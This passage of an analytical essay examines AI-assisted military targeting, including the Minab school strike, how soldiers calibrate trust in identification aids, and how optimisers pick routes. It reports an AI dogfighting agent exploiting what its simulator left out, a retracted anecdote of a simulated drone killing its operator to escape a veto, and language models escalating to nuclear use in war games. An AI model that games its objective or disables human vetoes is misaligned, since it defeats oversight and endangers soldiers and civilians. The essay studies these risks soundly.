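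Most of the leaks point to bad data. In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that the school had been on a target list, probably through an intelligence error. Just Security's summary of the preliminary inquiry attributes the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school was on the site of a military base, but satellite images showed newly added walls and a separate entrance. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the target without comparing old and new images. A reviewer with 12 minutes and both images could have made that comparison, but would have found no problem with only 72 seconds and the old record.

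There are two accounts of why the data stayed out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note because the military's systems did not exchange data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN story in which three sources said the targeting platform itself contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, which officials ignored for "expediency".

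Both could be true, but they need different fixes. If the note never reached the planners, the military needs to connect its databases. If the warnings were on the screen, even a 72-second review was long enough to read them, and the failure was a policy set above the operator's level. Software could then block any target whose verification has expired until a named officer overrides the block, which would at least leave a record of who decided that speed mattered more than verification.

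The evidence that AI caused the strike is weaker. O'Connor lists "over-reliance on AI" among the causes given in media reports, alongside old intelligence and ignored warnings. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. It also reported that Anthropic's Claude, which works with Maven, helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder, by contrast, says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but neither account shows that a model picked the school.

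In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan concludes that outdated intelligence was the likely cause, and Lawfare and Baker also think the argument over Claude misses the point. On present evidence they are probably right. Still, software can make a stale record more dangerous without choosing anything. A ten-year-old entry may look recently checked when it appears on the same screen as this morning's drone pictures. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies current military tasks can speed up such errors.

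Lewis is more worried about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. That check does not have to keep pace with the war, and at Minab it too was slow. Cohen reported for CNN in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the military had finished the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, but leaders had not ordered the third, a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike. The Associated Press found in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) that more than 120 days had passed without a final accounting. If the cause was an old entry in a database, other old entries may have stayed there while the bombing continued.

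Marijan also describes an American air strike in 2024 that killed an Iraqi student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, who was 20. An investigation by The Independent and Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. Their acknowledgment establishes that the software was part of the process, but not that it made the mistake or that a reviewer deferred to it.

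### When every strike is lawful

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany raise a problem that would remain even if reviewers never made a mistake. The law of war does not require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike every target. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. An army that strikes them all may cause far more destruction than before without breaking the law. He and Shany call this an erosion of restraint.

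The main reply is that software may also tell fighters from civilians better than people do, which Shereshevsky accepts as possible. But if an army makes *n* times as many strikes, total civilian harm falls only if the average harm per strike drops to less than 1/*n* of what it was. With ten times as many strikes, that means a cut of more than 90 per cent. This assumes that the extra strikes do not shorten the war or replace something worse, such as shelling a whole district.

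The Iran campaign does little to support the hope of a shorter war. By July the head of US Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", yet O'Connor describes Iran as still striking US forces in November. Feldstein thinks that leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory. The exhausted list also roughly fits what Shereshevsky and Shany would predict, since an army that can strike all its listed targets no longer has to choose among them. But one war is weak evidence, and Shereshevsky stresses that the argument is theoretical. He leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without the software, or would bomb as widely as their human planners could manage.

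One of their proposals is to presume a strike unlawful if software helped to select the target and the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" would be hard to define, and that the defending side might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. A fixed threshold would also give an army a reason to hide the software's part in a decision, or to return to slower methods that may identify targets less accurately.

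Armies also have to ask for better identification. Lewis says they rarely request AI features to prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. The same image-recognition software that finds a missile launcher could compare old and new pictures of every site on a target list and flag a new wall or a playground. At 10,000 recommendations a day, a reviewer would still need the time to look at the flag and the authority to stop the strike.

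## Matching trust to the system's reliability

Nobody at a headquarters or on a patrol can check every recommendation, so people have to decide which ones to act on unchecked. How well they decide depends on how well their trust fits the system. Besides calibration, the match between trust and reliability, Lee and See describe resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's ability changes. A squad leader with poor resolution trusts a headset that is right 60 per cent of the time almost as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. The squad leader may need to trust the headset's labels on tanks, doubt its labels on pickup trucks, and doubt both after dusk.

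Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned. The crew probably trusted the system as much as its long record justified, which was too much after the malfunction.

People can base trust on what a system has done, how it works, or what its designers built it for. Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose, and note that trust based on only one can be fragile. If the squad leader knows only the headset's record, she has to see mistakes before she adjusts her trust. If she also knows that the software was trained mostly on pictures of army vehicles, she can expect errors with improvised ones before she sees any.

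Choosing suspicious soldiers would not solve the problem. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4 per cent of automation failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest as a possible explanation that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust.

### How sure a soldier needs to be

Even perfectly calibrated trust only gives the squad leader a probability. Whether she should act on it depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the chance that the truck is hostile, *L1* the loss from engaging it if it is not, and *L2* the loss from holding back if it is. Firing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L1*, and holding back has an expected loss of *pL2*. Firing is therefore better only if

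*p* > *L1* / (*L1* + *L2*).

If a wrong engagement is 20 times as bad as wrongly holding back, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95 per cent. The figures in this example are illustrative. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* lists some of the harms behind each loss. Attacking civilians can quickly undo efforts to win local support, while mistaking enemies for friends lets them manoeuvre unhindered. Nobody can measure these losses precisely, so a commander should choose the ratio before the patrol.

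A classifier advertised as "95 per cent accurate" may fall short of the threshold it appears to meet. Suppose it correctly labels 95 per cent of hostile vehicles and 95 per cent of all others, and one vehicle in five is hostile. Out of 1,000 vehicles, it correctly labels 190 of the 200 hostile ones and wrongly labels 40 of the other 800 as hostile. The "hostile" label is therefore correct for 190 of 230 vehicles, or 83 per cent, for the same reason that most overload alarms may be false.

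A second check can make a hostile label more reliable. If the check is 90 per cent accurate and independent of the label, it confirms 171 of the 190 hostile vehicles and wrongly confirms 4 of the other 40. When it confirms the label on the truck, the probability that the truck is hostile rises from about 83 per cent (190 of 230) to about 98 per cent (171 of 175).

| Evidence about the truck | Chance that it is hostile | Above the 95% threshold? |
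|---|---|---|
| "Hostile" label alone | 83% | No |
| Label, and an independent check agrees | 98% | Yes |
| Label, but an independent check disagrees | 35% | No |
| Label, and a check agrees that repeats half of the label's false alarms | 90% | No |
| Label and independent check agree, but only one vehicle in fifty is hostile | 78% | No |

A check is independent if it is no more likely to fail on the trucks the label gets wrong than on other trucks. A second program trained on the same pictures would probably not be independent, and neither would a second look at the same drone video. A soldier who has already heard "hostile truck" over the radio is not fully independent either. A different kind of evidence, such as a radio intercept or a soldier's view from the far side of the yard, is more likely to fail on different trucks. In the example, the result drops below the threshold if the check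 repeats more than 8 of the label's 40 false alarms.

The threshold depends on the action, so the same label can justify one decision and not another. If taking cover needlessly is only a twentieth as bad as being caught in the open, the squad leader should take cover whenever the chance of a hostile truck exceeds about 5 per cent, and the label alone is more than enough to justify doing so.

No ratio of losses can make an unlawful attack lawful. If a commander decided that missing an enemy was 20 times as bad as killing a farmer, the formula would permit firing at someone who had only a 5 per cent chance of being an enemy. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and forbids attacks on lawful targets if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which binds most states but not the United States, requires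 soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The Pentagon's law of war manual has included a similar presumption since 2023. These rules give no percentage. A commander must first establish that an attack would be lawful, and can then use the threshold only as a further restriction.

### Telling soldiers how reliable the system is

The easiest remedy is to tell operators beforehand how often the system is right, which takes no time at the moment of decision. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). Such a system sends a signal to a target, and a friendly soldier's transponder replies. If no reply comes, the system labels the target "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Twenty-four participants used simulated aids of differing reliability. The half who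 were told how reliable each aid was adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the others.

In *Beyond Identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson found that people relied on an identification aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's answer with its reliability than when it showed the two separately.

People can know about a fault and still fail to correct for it. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, found that a ten-second lag in data on friendly positions led to more false alarms, and that participants were biased towards engaging even when told about the lag. To correct for it, they would have had to work out how far each soldier might have moved, which is much harder than remembering that the data are late.

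A briefing can also change soldiers' reliance on a system without good reason. In a study by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. A vague claim like this could therefore make soldiers rely on a poor system. A more useful briefing would give the share of "hostile" labels that were correct in tests with local vehicles, because a soldier can compare that figure with the threshold.

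### Confidence scores on each label

A briefing describes labels in general, so many designers also show a confidence score for each label. These scores are often too high. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct them. Each of 200 participants watched 50 one-second animations of coloured dots. An AI named one colour as more common and gave its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right, then saw the correct answer. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence score meant.

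One group had an overconfident AI, which was right only about half the time when it reported 75 per cent confidence. The group's accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten trials to 87 per cent in the last ten, in an experiment that took about nine minutes.

Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a simple model. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is how likely a person thinks it is to be right, then

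log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

*b* is her general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly she responds to its score. With *b* at 0 and *w* at 1, she takes the score at face value. If *b* falls to about −1.1 and *w* stays at 1, she treats a score of 75 per cent as an even chance. After each trial, she adjusts both values in proportion to how much the outcome surprised her.

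A squad leader cannot match her trust to the system's reliability unless she finds out whether the system was right. On patrol, a truck may drive away before she learns whether it was hostile, so she would have to do most of this learning in training.

Pilots may also be slow to adjust their trust during a mission. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 14 military pilots and 14 novices in an F-16 simulator, directing four uncrewed aircraft. In each mission they had to tell real air-defence targets from decoys among five contacts, each with a confidence score. A score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. In one mission the first three scores were accurate and the last two misleading, and in another the order was reversed. Of two more missions, one had only accurate scores and the other only misleading ones.

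Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 as they flew. Their ratings averaged 3.82 in missions that began with accurate scores and 2.37 in those that began with misleading ones. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust and that later changes in accuracy did not significantly alter it. With only 28 people and two contacts after each change, the experiment could easily have missed a modest adjustment. But a squad leader may also have only a few labels from which to notice a fault.

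Better-calibrated trust does not always lead to better decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust in an AI but were not enough to improve the decisions they made with it. This could happen if people have no useful knowledge to add when the score is low. People may also ignore the score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the score was not a strong predictor of whether people switched answers.

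The squad leader also can't tell from a low score what to do next. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that identification software should convey ambiguity and ignorance as well as uncertainty. If two good sources disagree about the truck, she needs to find out why, but if no camera has had a clear view of it, she needs to send the drone.

Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026), in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, propose showing a source's track record instead of the software's confidence in one answer. The basic score is the positive evidence divided by all the evidence, including unclear evidence. If other sources have confirmed 18 of a drone's reports, contradicted 2 and left 5 unresolved, its score is 18/25, or 72 per cent. Users can choose how cautiously the score changes.

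In an earlier search-and-rescue simulation, teams with more cautious settings took longer to decide. Participants chose their own settings, though, so careful people may have picked cautious ones. The simulation conveyed the scores mainly in speech or text, and Wilchek and colleagues say the best way to show them in a headset is still an open question. The method also depends on independent sources. If two drones use the same software and a decoy fools both, their agreement will raise both scores.

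### Explanations

Recent experiments with written explanations give little support for the plausible idea that soldiers will be better at spotting mistakes if they know why the software chose a label. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on an AI more, and much of the increase came when its prediction was wrong. People's accuracy hardly changed, and the most persuasive style made them much slower.

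Steyvers and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments with 301 participants, which *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises. Longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not change people's confidence in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI. The AI's stated certainty had a small effect on their confidence.

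*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. For the truck, the software could outline the object it took for a gun barrel, so that the squad leader can see at a glance whether it is a drainpipe. A 40-word paragraph about the vehicle's features would take her about ten seconds to read, and she would still have to look at the truck.

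### Answering first and checking before acting

Another approach is to withhold the label until the soldier has made her own judgement. According to *AI Watchdog*, methods like this reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But three such methods failed to reduce bias in an experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk (*n* = 373), particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

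In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, answering first added 17 seconds, which would be a long delay for a soldier under fire. People also dislike being made to think harder. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the methods that most reduced over-reliance in earlier research were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Soldiers who find a step cumbersome are likely to try to get around it, for example by entering the same first answer every time.

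Time pressure weakens the influence of a person's own first answer. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts answered before seeing the AI's advice, and a measure of how heavily they relied on the AI rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one.

Required verification goes further, because the soldier has to obtain new evidence before she acts. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti which found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage critical engagement and independent verification. The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much time this is worth. Consider the 230 trucks with a "hostile" label:

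1. On the label alone, the squad leader should hold back every time, so she misses 190 hostile trucks.
2. With the independent check, she engages 175 trucks, 4 of them wrongly, and misses 19 hostile ones.
3. If each wrong engagement counts as 20 misses, her total loss falls from 190 to 80 + 19 = 99.
4. The check therefore saves 91 / 230, or about 0.4 of a miss per truck.

If each second of delay does 1 per cent as much harm as a miss, the check is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 40 seconds. A drone already behind the barn might finish in that time, but one that has to fly from the road might not. If the truck's crew is about to fire, each second of delay does far more harm, and there may be no time to check.

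Some checks are nearly instant but answer only part of the question. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers fired live ammunition with a rifle-mounted identification aid that was either 100 or 60 per cent reliable. The aid's reliability affected how often they fired on friendly targets, and using it hardly slowed them down. The squad leader could use a similar device to confirm that a truck belongs to her own army, but not to find out whether an unknown truck belongs to a farmer.

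Ticking a box marked "I have verified this target" would take a soldier a second or two, but it would add no evidence if she had looked only at the picture the software used. It would be better to require her to name a second source, except when she is under attack.

### Talking before deciding

Soldiers already check each other's judgment independently, but an automated aid can weaken that check. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Army research psychologist Michael Hay describes NASA flight-deck experiments in which some crews had electronic checklists with automated cues and others had paper checklists. When the cues were wrong, crews with the electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less before deciding. Mosier, Palmer and Degani published an experiment of this type in 1992. About three in four crews with the most automated checklist shut down the wrong engine,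 compared with one in four using paper.

*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, found that two-person crews were no less prone to automation bias errors than people working alone. Both people may assume that an automated cue is right, or each may assume that the other has checked it.

At the farm, a soldier who would once have called out "tractor by the barn" may keep quiet if everyone can see a label on it. The squad could check the labels independently by hiding them from one soldier and having him describe the vehicle before anyone tells him what the headset shows. A short description might take five seconds on the radio. The squad leader would also have to welcome disagreement, because a private who contradicts both his leader and the machine takes a risk.

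### Training with deliberate failures

People tend to take a warning about a system more seriously after they have seen the system fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). Twenty-four participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, half saw the aid make mistakes, while the others were only told that it could. Those who had seen the mistakes later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis.

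The training reduced complacency, but even participants who had seen failures did not check everything they should have. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. Failures in training do no direct harm in the field, but the extra checks they encourage take time on every later decision, including the many on which the aid is right.

If instructors make the headset wrong half the time in training to save hours, soldiers may learn to distrust a system that is usually right. Instructors can avoid this by telling soldiers that they have added extra failures and by giving the real failure rate. Early accuracy anchored trust in the F-16 simulator, so it would also be wise to mix failures with successes from the first day. A flawless or disastrous first morning could leave soldiers with a lasting false impression of the system.

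Hay wants the Army to run such training in conditions close to combat, with soldiers who are short of sleep and have poor communications. That would address a weakness in the evidence, because the process-plant participants were not soldiers and were not under fire.

### What undoes calibration

After a software update, soldiers may have to relearn how far to trust a system. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) showed that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make its users' decisions worse. For example, the squad leader may have learned to double-check labels on tractors. If an update fixes those labels but introduces a few errors on horse trailers, the headset makes fewer mistakes overall, but she still checks the tractors and trusts the trailer labels. The supplier should therefore list the types of vehicle whose labels have changed, and soldiers should practise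 on those before they next go out.

New terrain can change the system's reliability even when the software stays the same. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, give the example of an AI trained on rural surroundings and then used in a city. A city street would probably contain a smaller share of hostile vehicles. Even if the labels stayed equally accurate for each type of vehicle, a label and an independent check that were good enough at the farm might therefore fall well short in the city, as the last row of the table shows.

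An enemy can go further and make the software wrong when it is most confident. An inflatable tank in an open field may look more like the training pictures than a real one under a net, so the software would label the decoy a tank with more confidence than the real one. People are bad at learning that high confidence can signal an error. When Li and Steyvers reversed the confidence scores, so that a high score usually meant a wrong answer, 44 per cent of participants were still right in no more than 60 per cent of the last 20 trials. In the other groups, fewer than 15 per cent did so badly. The participants saw the correct answer every time, but a squad leader might never learn that she had been looking at a decoy.

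Long runs without error change trust more slowly. In the model, each correct answer raises general trust a little, even if the system has not improved. A headset that is wrong one time in ten has about a 12 per cent chance of getting 20 labels in a row right. In a company with many headsets, some soldiers will probably have such a run in their first week and conclude that theirs never fails.

Finally, soldiers may lose the skill they need to check the machine. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach Army officers, argue that judgement develops through practice, so commanders who repeatedly defer to AI may weaken theirs even if the AI's advice is good. They draw on Aristotle rather than measurements, but there is some evidence from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it for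 other patients. The share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so other changes at the time may explain the fall.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but many had trouble tracking their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Checking a label is more like these mental tasks than like handling the controls.

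In the earlier example, the independent check that is right 90 per cent of the time might be the squad leader looking at the truck herself. If a year of relying on labels reduced her accuracy to 75 per cent, a truck that she and the headset both judged hostile would be hostile only 93 per cent of the time, which is below the threshold, even though the headset was as accurate as before. She would need regular practice at identifying vehicles with the labels turned off, and her commander would need to use her scores to judge whether she was still accurate enough to serve as the independent check.

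## When the instructions come from an optimiser

A squad leader can check a label by looking at the truck. If the headset tells her to take a particular route, looking at the ground is not enough, because the instruction also depends on how much danger somebody was willing to accept to save time. The software behind such an instruction is an optimiser, a system that searches for the action scoring best on a numerical objective. It needs four things:

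1. An objective, which turns each outcome into a number, such as the minutes a route takes plus a penalty for risk.
2. Constraints, which rule some actions out altogether, such as any route through a marked minefield.
3. A model of the world, which predicts the result of each action from maps, drone pictures and records of past ambushes.
4. A search, which generates many routes, scores each one using the model and picks the best.

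Only the search happens at the farm. People settle most of the rest beforehand, often far away and without this farm in mind.

### How one number picks the route

Suppose, for illustration, that route A takes 12 minutes with a 2 per cent risk of a casualty, and route B takes 20 minutes with a 0.5 per cent risk. If the objective counts each percentage point of risk as *w* minutes, the scores are 12 + 2*w* for A and 20 + 0.5*w* for B. The lower score wins, so the software picks A if

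12 + 2*w* < 20 + 0.5*w*, or *w* < 8 / 1.5, which is about 5.3.

| Minutes per percentage point of risk (*w*) | Score of A | Score of B | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 21.5 | Take route A |
| 5 | 22 | 22.5 | Take route A |
| 10 | 32 | 25 | Take route B |

One percentage point of risk means one casualty in every hundred such patrols. Setting *w* at 5.3 therefore means accepting up to about nine hours (530 minutes) of delay to prevent one casualty, and setting it at 3 means accepting up to five hours. A low figure might be right if another squad is under fire and waiting for help, but it would be hard to defend on a routine patrol, and the squad leader hears the same instruction, "take route A", in both cases.

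She also cannot tell from the instruction what the designers left out of the objective. Suppose a fight on route A would put a family in the farmhouse at a 1 per cent risk, and a fight on route B at 0.1 per cent. If the objective counts each percentage point of that risk as *v* minutes, and *w* is 3, A scores 18 + *v* and B scores 21.5 + 0.1*v*. The software should then choose A only if *v* is below about 3.9. Leaving civilians out of the objective sets *v* at zero, which has the same effect as deciding that their safety is worth no delay.

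The predictions matter as much as the weights. If the true risk on route A is 3 per cent, A is better only when *w* is below 3.2, so with *w* at 4, a prediction of 2 per cent sends the squad down the wrong route. No army has enough records for a single ditch to tell a 2 per cent risk from a 3 per cent risk, which would take records from well over a thousand similar patrols.

### Why searching harder can make a plan look too good

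Human planners also work from faulty estimates, but an optimiser picks the plan with the best estimate, which may be the best only because it is wrong in the plan's favour. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. Suppose all the available routes are equally good, and the software's scores for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of three minutes. The best-looking of 10 routes will then seem about 4.6 minutes better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 will seem about 9.7 minutes better. A faster computer makes the problem worse if it uses the same model to compare more routes.

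Missing data can have a similar effect. The software can give its most confident ratings to the ground where it has the least data. A track may have no recorded ambushes because no patrol has ever used it, and a model that treats the lack of records as evidence of safety would score it as the safest way to the barn.

### Tactics learned in a simulator

Software can also learn to exploit what its simulator leaves out. In the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, Falco, an AI agent built by Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 instructor 5–0 in simulated F-16 dogfights. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reports that Falco trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. It practised in billions of fights against a league of 102 other agents, and won by turning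 hard from the start and taking shots from steep angles.

The simulation made these tactics easier than they would be in a real aircraft. Falco had perfect information about both aircraft, and it did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone 3,000 feet long rather than by firing a gun. The organisers had left out the training rules that keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and forbid shots from more than 135 degrees. The programme's manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, said both sides routinely broke those limits. The human pilot, call sign Banger, said that years of obeying them had made him hold back, and that "the AI would exploit that".

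Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. The rules exist to prevent collisions in training and would not apply in a war. Banger said he would love an autonomous aircraft to take that shot at a real enemy. Perfect information is a clearer problem, because tactics that depend on it may fail with a real radar.

Developers can often correct an objective once they notice what the software is doing. Heron's earlier agents had dropped below the minimum altitude in almost half of defensive situations, and the company focused on eliminating this before the final. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes rewards that the runner-up's developers shaped specifically for dogfights. This kind of correction works well for two aircraft in an empty sky, where a crash is obvious and developers can replay the fight as often as they like. But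 if a simulator contains no civilians, a simulated squad loses no points for actions that would endanger them.

For real flights, DARPA's engineers wrote safety rules into the software that flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, against a crewed fighter. The Washington Times (2024) reports that they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video that Breaking Defense (2024) describes. The agencies did not say which aircraft won, so it is unclear how much the rules reduced the X-62A's fighting ability.

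A better-known example of an AI exploiting its objective never happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a London conference about a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from attacking targets. He later said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation. The story still illustrates how a badly written objective could reward a system for disabling a human veto.

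### The Air Force's trials of AI-generated plans

The US Air Force has published figures on AI planning from its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials. Software teams in these trials build planning tools for battle managers, the staff who match aircraft and weapons to targets.

In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff in the second trial had produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools had produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that he also said some of the AI plans were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather. Claude blamed the two-week development time and expected later tools to do better.

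The official account, published by Air University, says the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Both descriptions can be true, because human plans contain errors too. But at the same error rate, a tool that works 400 times as fast also produces 400 times as many bad plans a minute. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. An officer would need more than 100 hours to spend one minute on each of one company's solutions. In practice the software has to select which few to show, so its objective shapes the officer's choice before the officer sees any options.

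According to the same account, a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. One fault therefore caused more than two thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations. A developer can remove most of the errors at once by correcting such a fault, but an army that uses the tool before the fault is found will keep receiving them.

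In the third trial, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best AI tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 per cent of the time and took under a minute. Human plans took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent met that standard. Seven teams took part, but the account gives no figures for the AI tools that did less well. The simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers added its effects by hand as events such as a closed airfield. The errors Claude mentioned involved sensors and weather, so the third trial may not have tested whether developers had fixed them.

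Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a good starting point. She may have been using one of the weaker tools, or a plan may count as viable and still need work. She could do that work because she had the time and training to see what was missing. A squad leader who receives the finished order does not have the rejected plans or the staff officer's view of the problem.

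In May 2026, the Air Force linked several tools so that one identified objects, the next matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third generated plans. An air battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* said his team could complete five or six tasks in the time one used to take, but the Air Force was still analysing the data. Errors can also build up along such a chain, as they do between a spoken order and a drone's flight. In *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, Edwards (2026) reported in September that researchers had collected workload data at a further trial, but her article gives no measurements.

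These trials test whether a plan would work, not whether it makes the right trade-off. Both routes past the farm are viable, so a tool could score 100 per cent for viability and still send every squad along the more dangerous one.

### The same choice in every headset

Armies have always accepted some danger to save time. A commander who sends soldiers by a dangerous route usually knows he is making that trade, and his soldiers can ask him why. When an optimiser chooses the route, the trade may follow from a number that a contractor chose for other reasons, and possibly nobody in the army ever decided to accept the extra casualties. If the software sends 200 patrols along routes like A instead of routes like B, it saves about 27 hours of marching in total and causes about three extra casualties.

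Sharing one planner also means that squads can all make the same mistake at once. If 100 squad leaders each have an independent 5 per cent chance of misreading the map each day, about five go wrong on a typical day, and the others can help them. If they all follow a planner that has a 5 per cent chance of using a wrong map, the average is still five, but on about one day in twenty all 100 go wrong. An enemy who worked out how the planner chose routes could also guess which ditch the next squad would use.

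### Language models given a goal

A language model doesn't usually score each option with a formula. Its priorities come partly from its training and partly from the wording of its instructions, so there may be no *w* for a commander to inspect. Researchers have mostly studied the effect on planning through war games about international crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found that all five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict.

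In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved giving ground, even when it was losing. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline and in 17 per cent of those without one. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

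The wording of the goal may matter even more. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The AI players avoided war when they set their own agendas, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the designers gave that side the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the objective or the models' own dispositions cause such escalation.

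If they are right about objectives, the reason may be that "on its terms" does not specify what winning is worth. "Secure the farm" has the same gap. A lieutenant given that order knows without being told that he should not burn the farm down, but software may need that limit in writing. Freedman makes a similar distinction in his foreword to the collection by Wright and colleagues, where he says that machines can describe a route to victory but cannot decide what counts as victory.

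A model can also give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models in many variations and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 per cent of the time. When a model answered the same escalation prompt five times, with the options reshuffled, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. These were multiple-choice questions with no correct answers, and they differ greatly from a squad-level decision such as choosing a ditch. Still, if a headset used a model with the same inconsistency, two squads in the same position could receive opposite orders for no reason that anyone could explain.

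### Ukraine's points for strikes

People also change their behaviour to raise a score, and the largest recent example is Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme. Units earn points for confirmed strikes and spend them on drones and other equipment in an online market. The Ministry of Defence describes the scheme as a direct incentive, with more resources going to units that destroy more targets.

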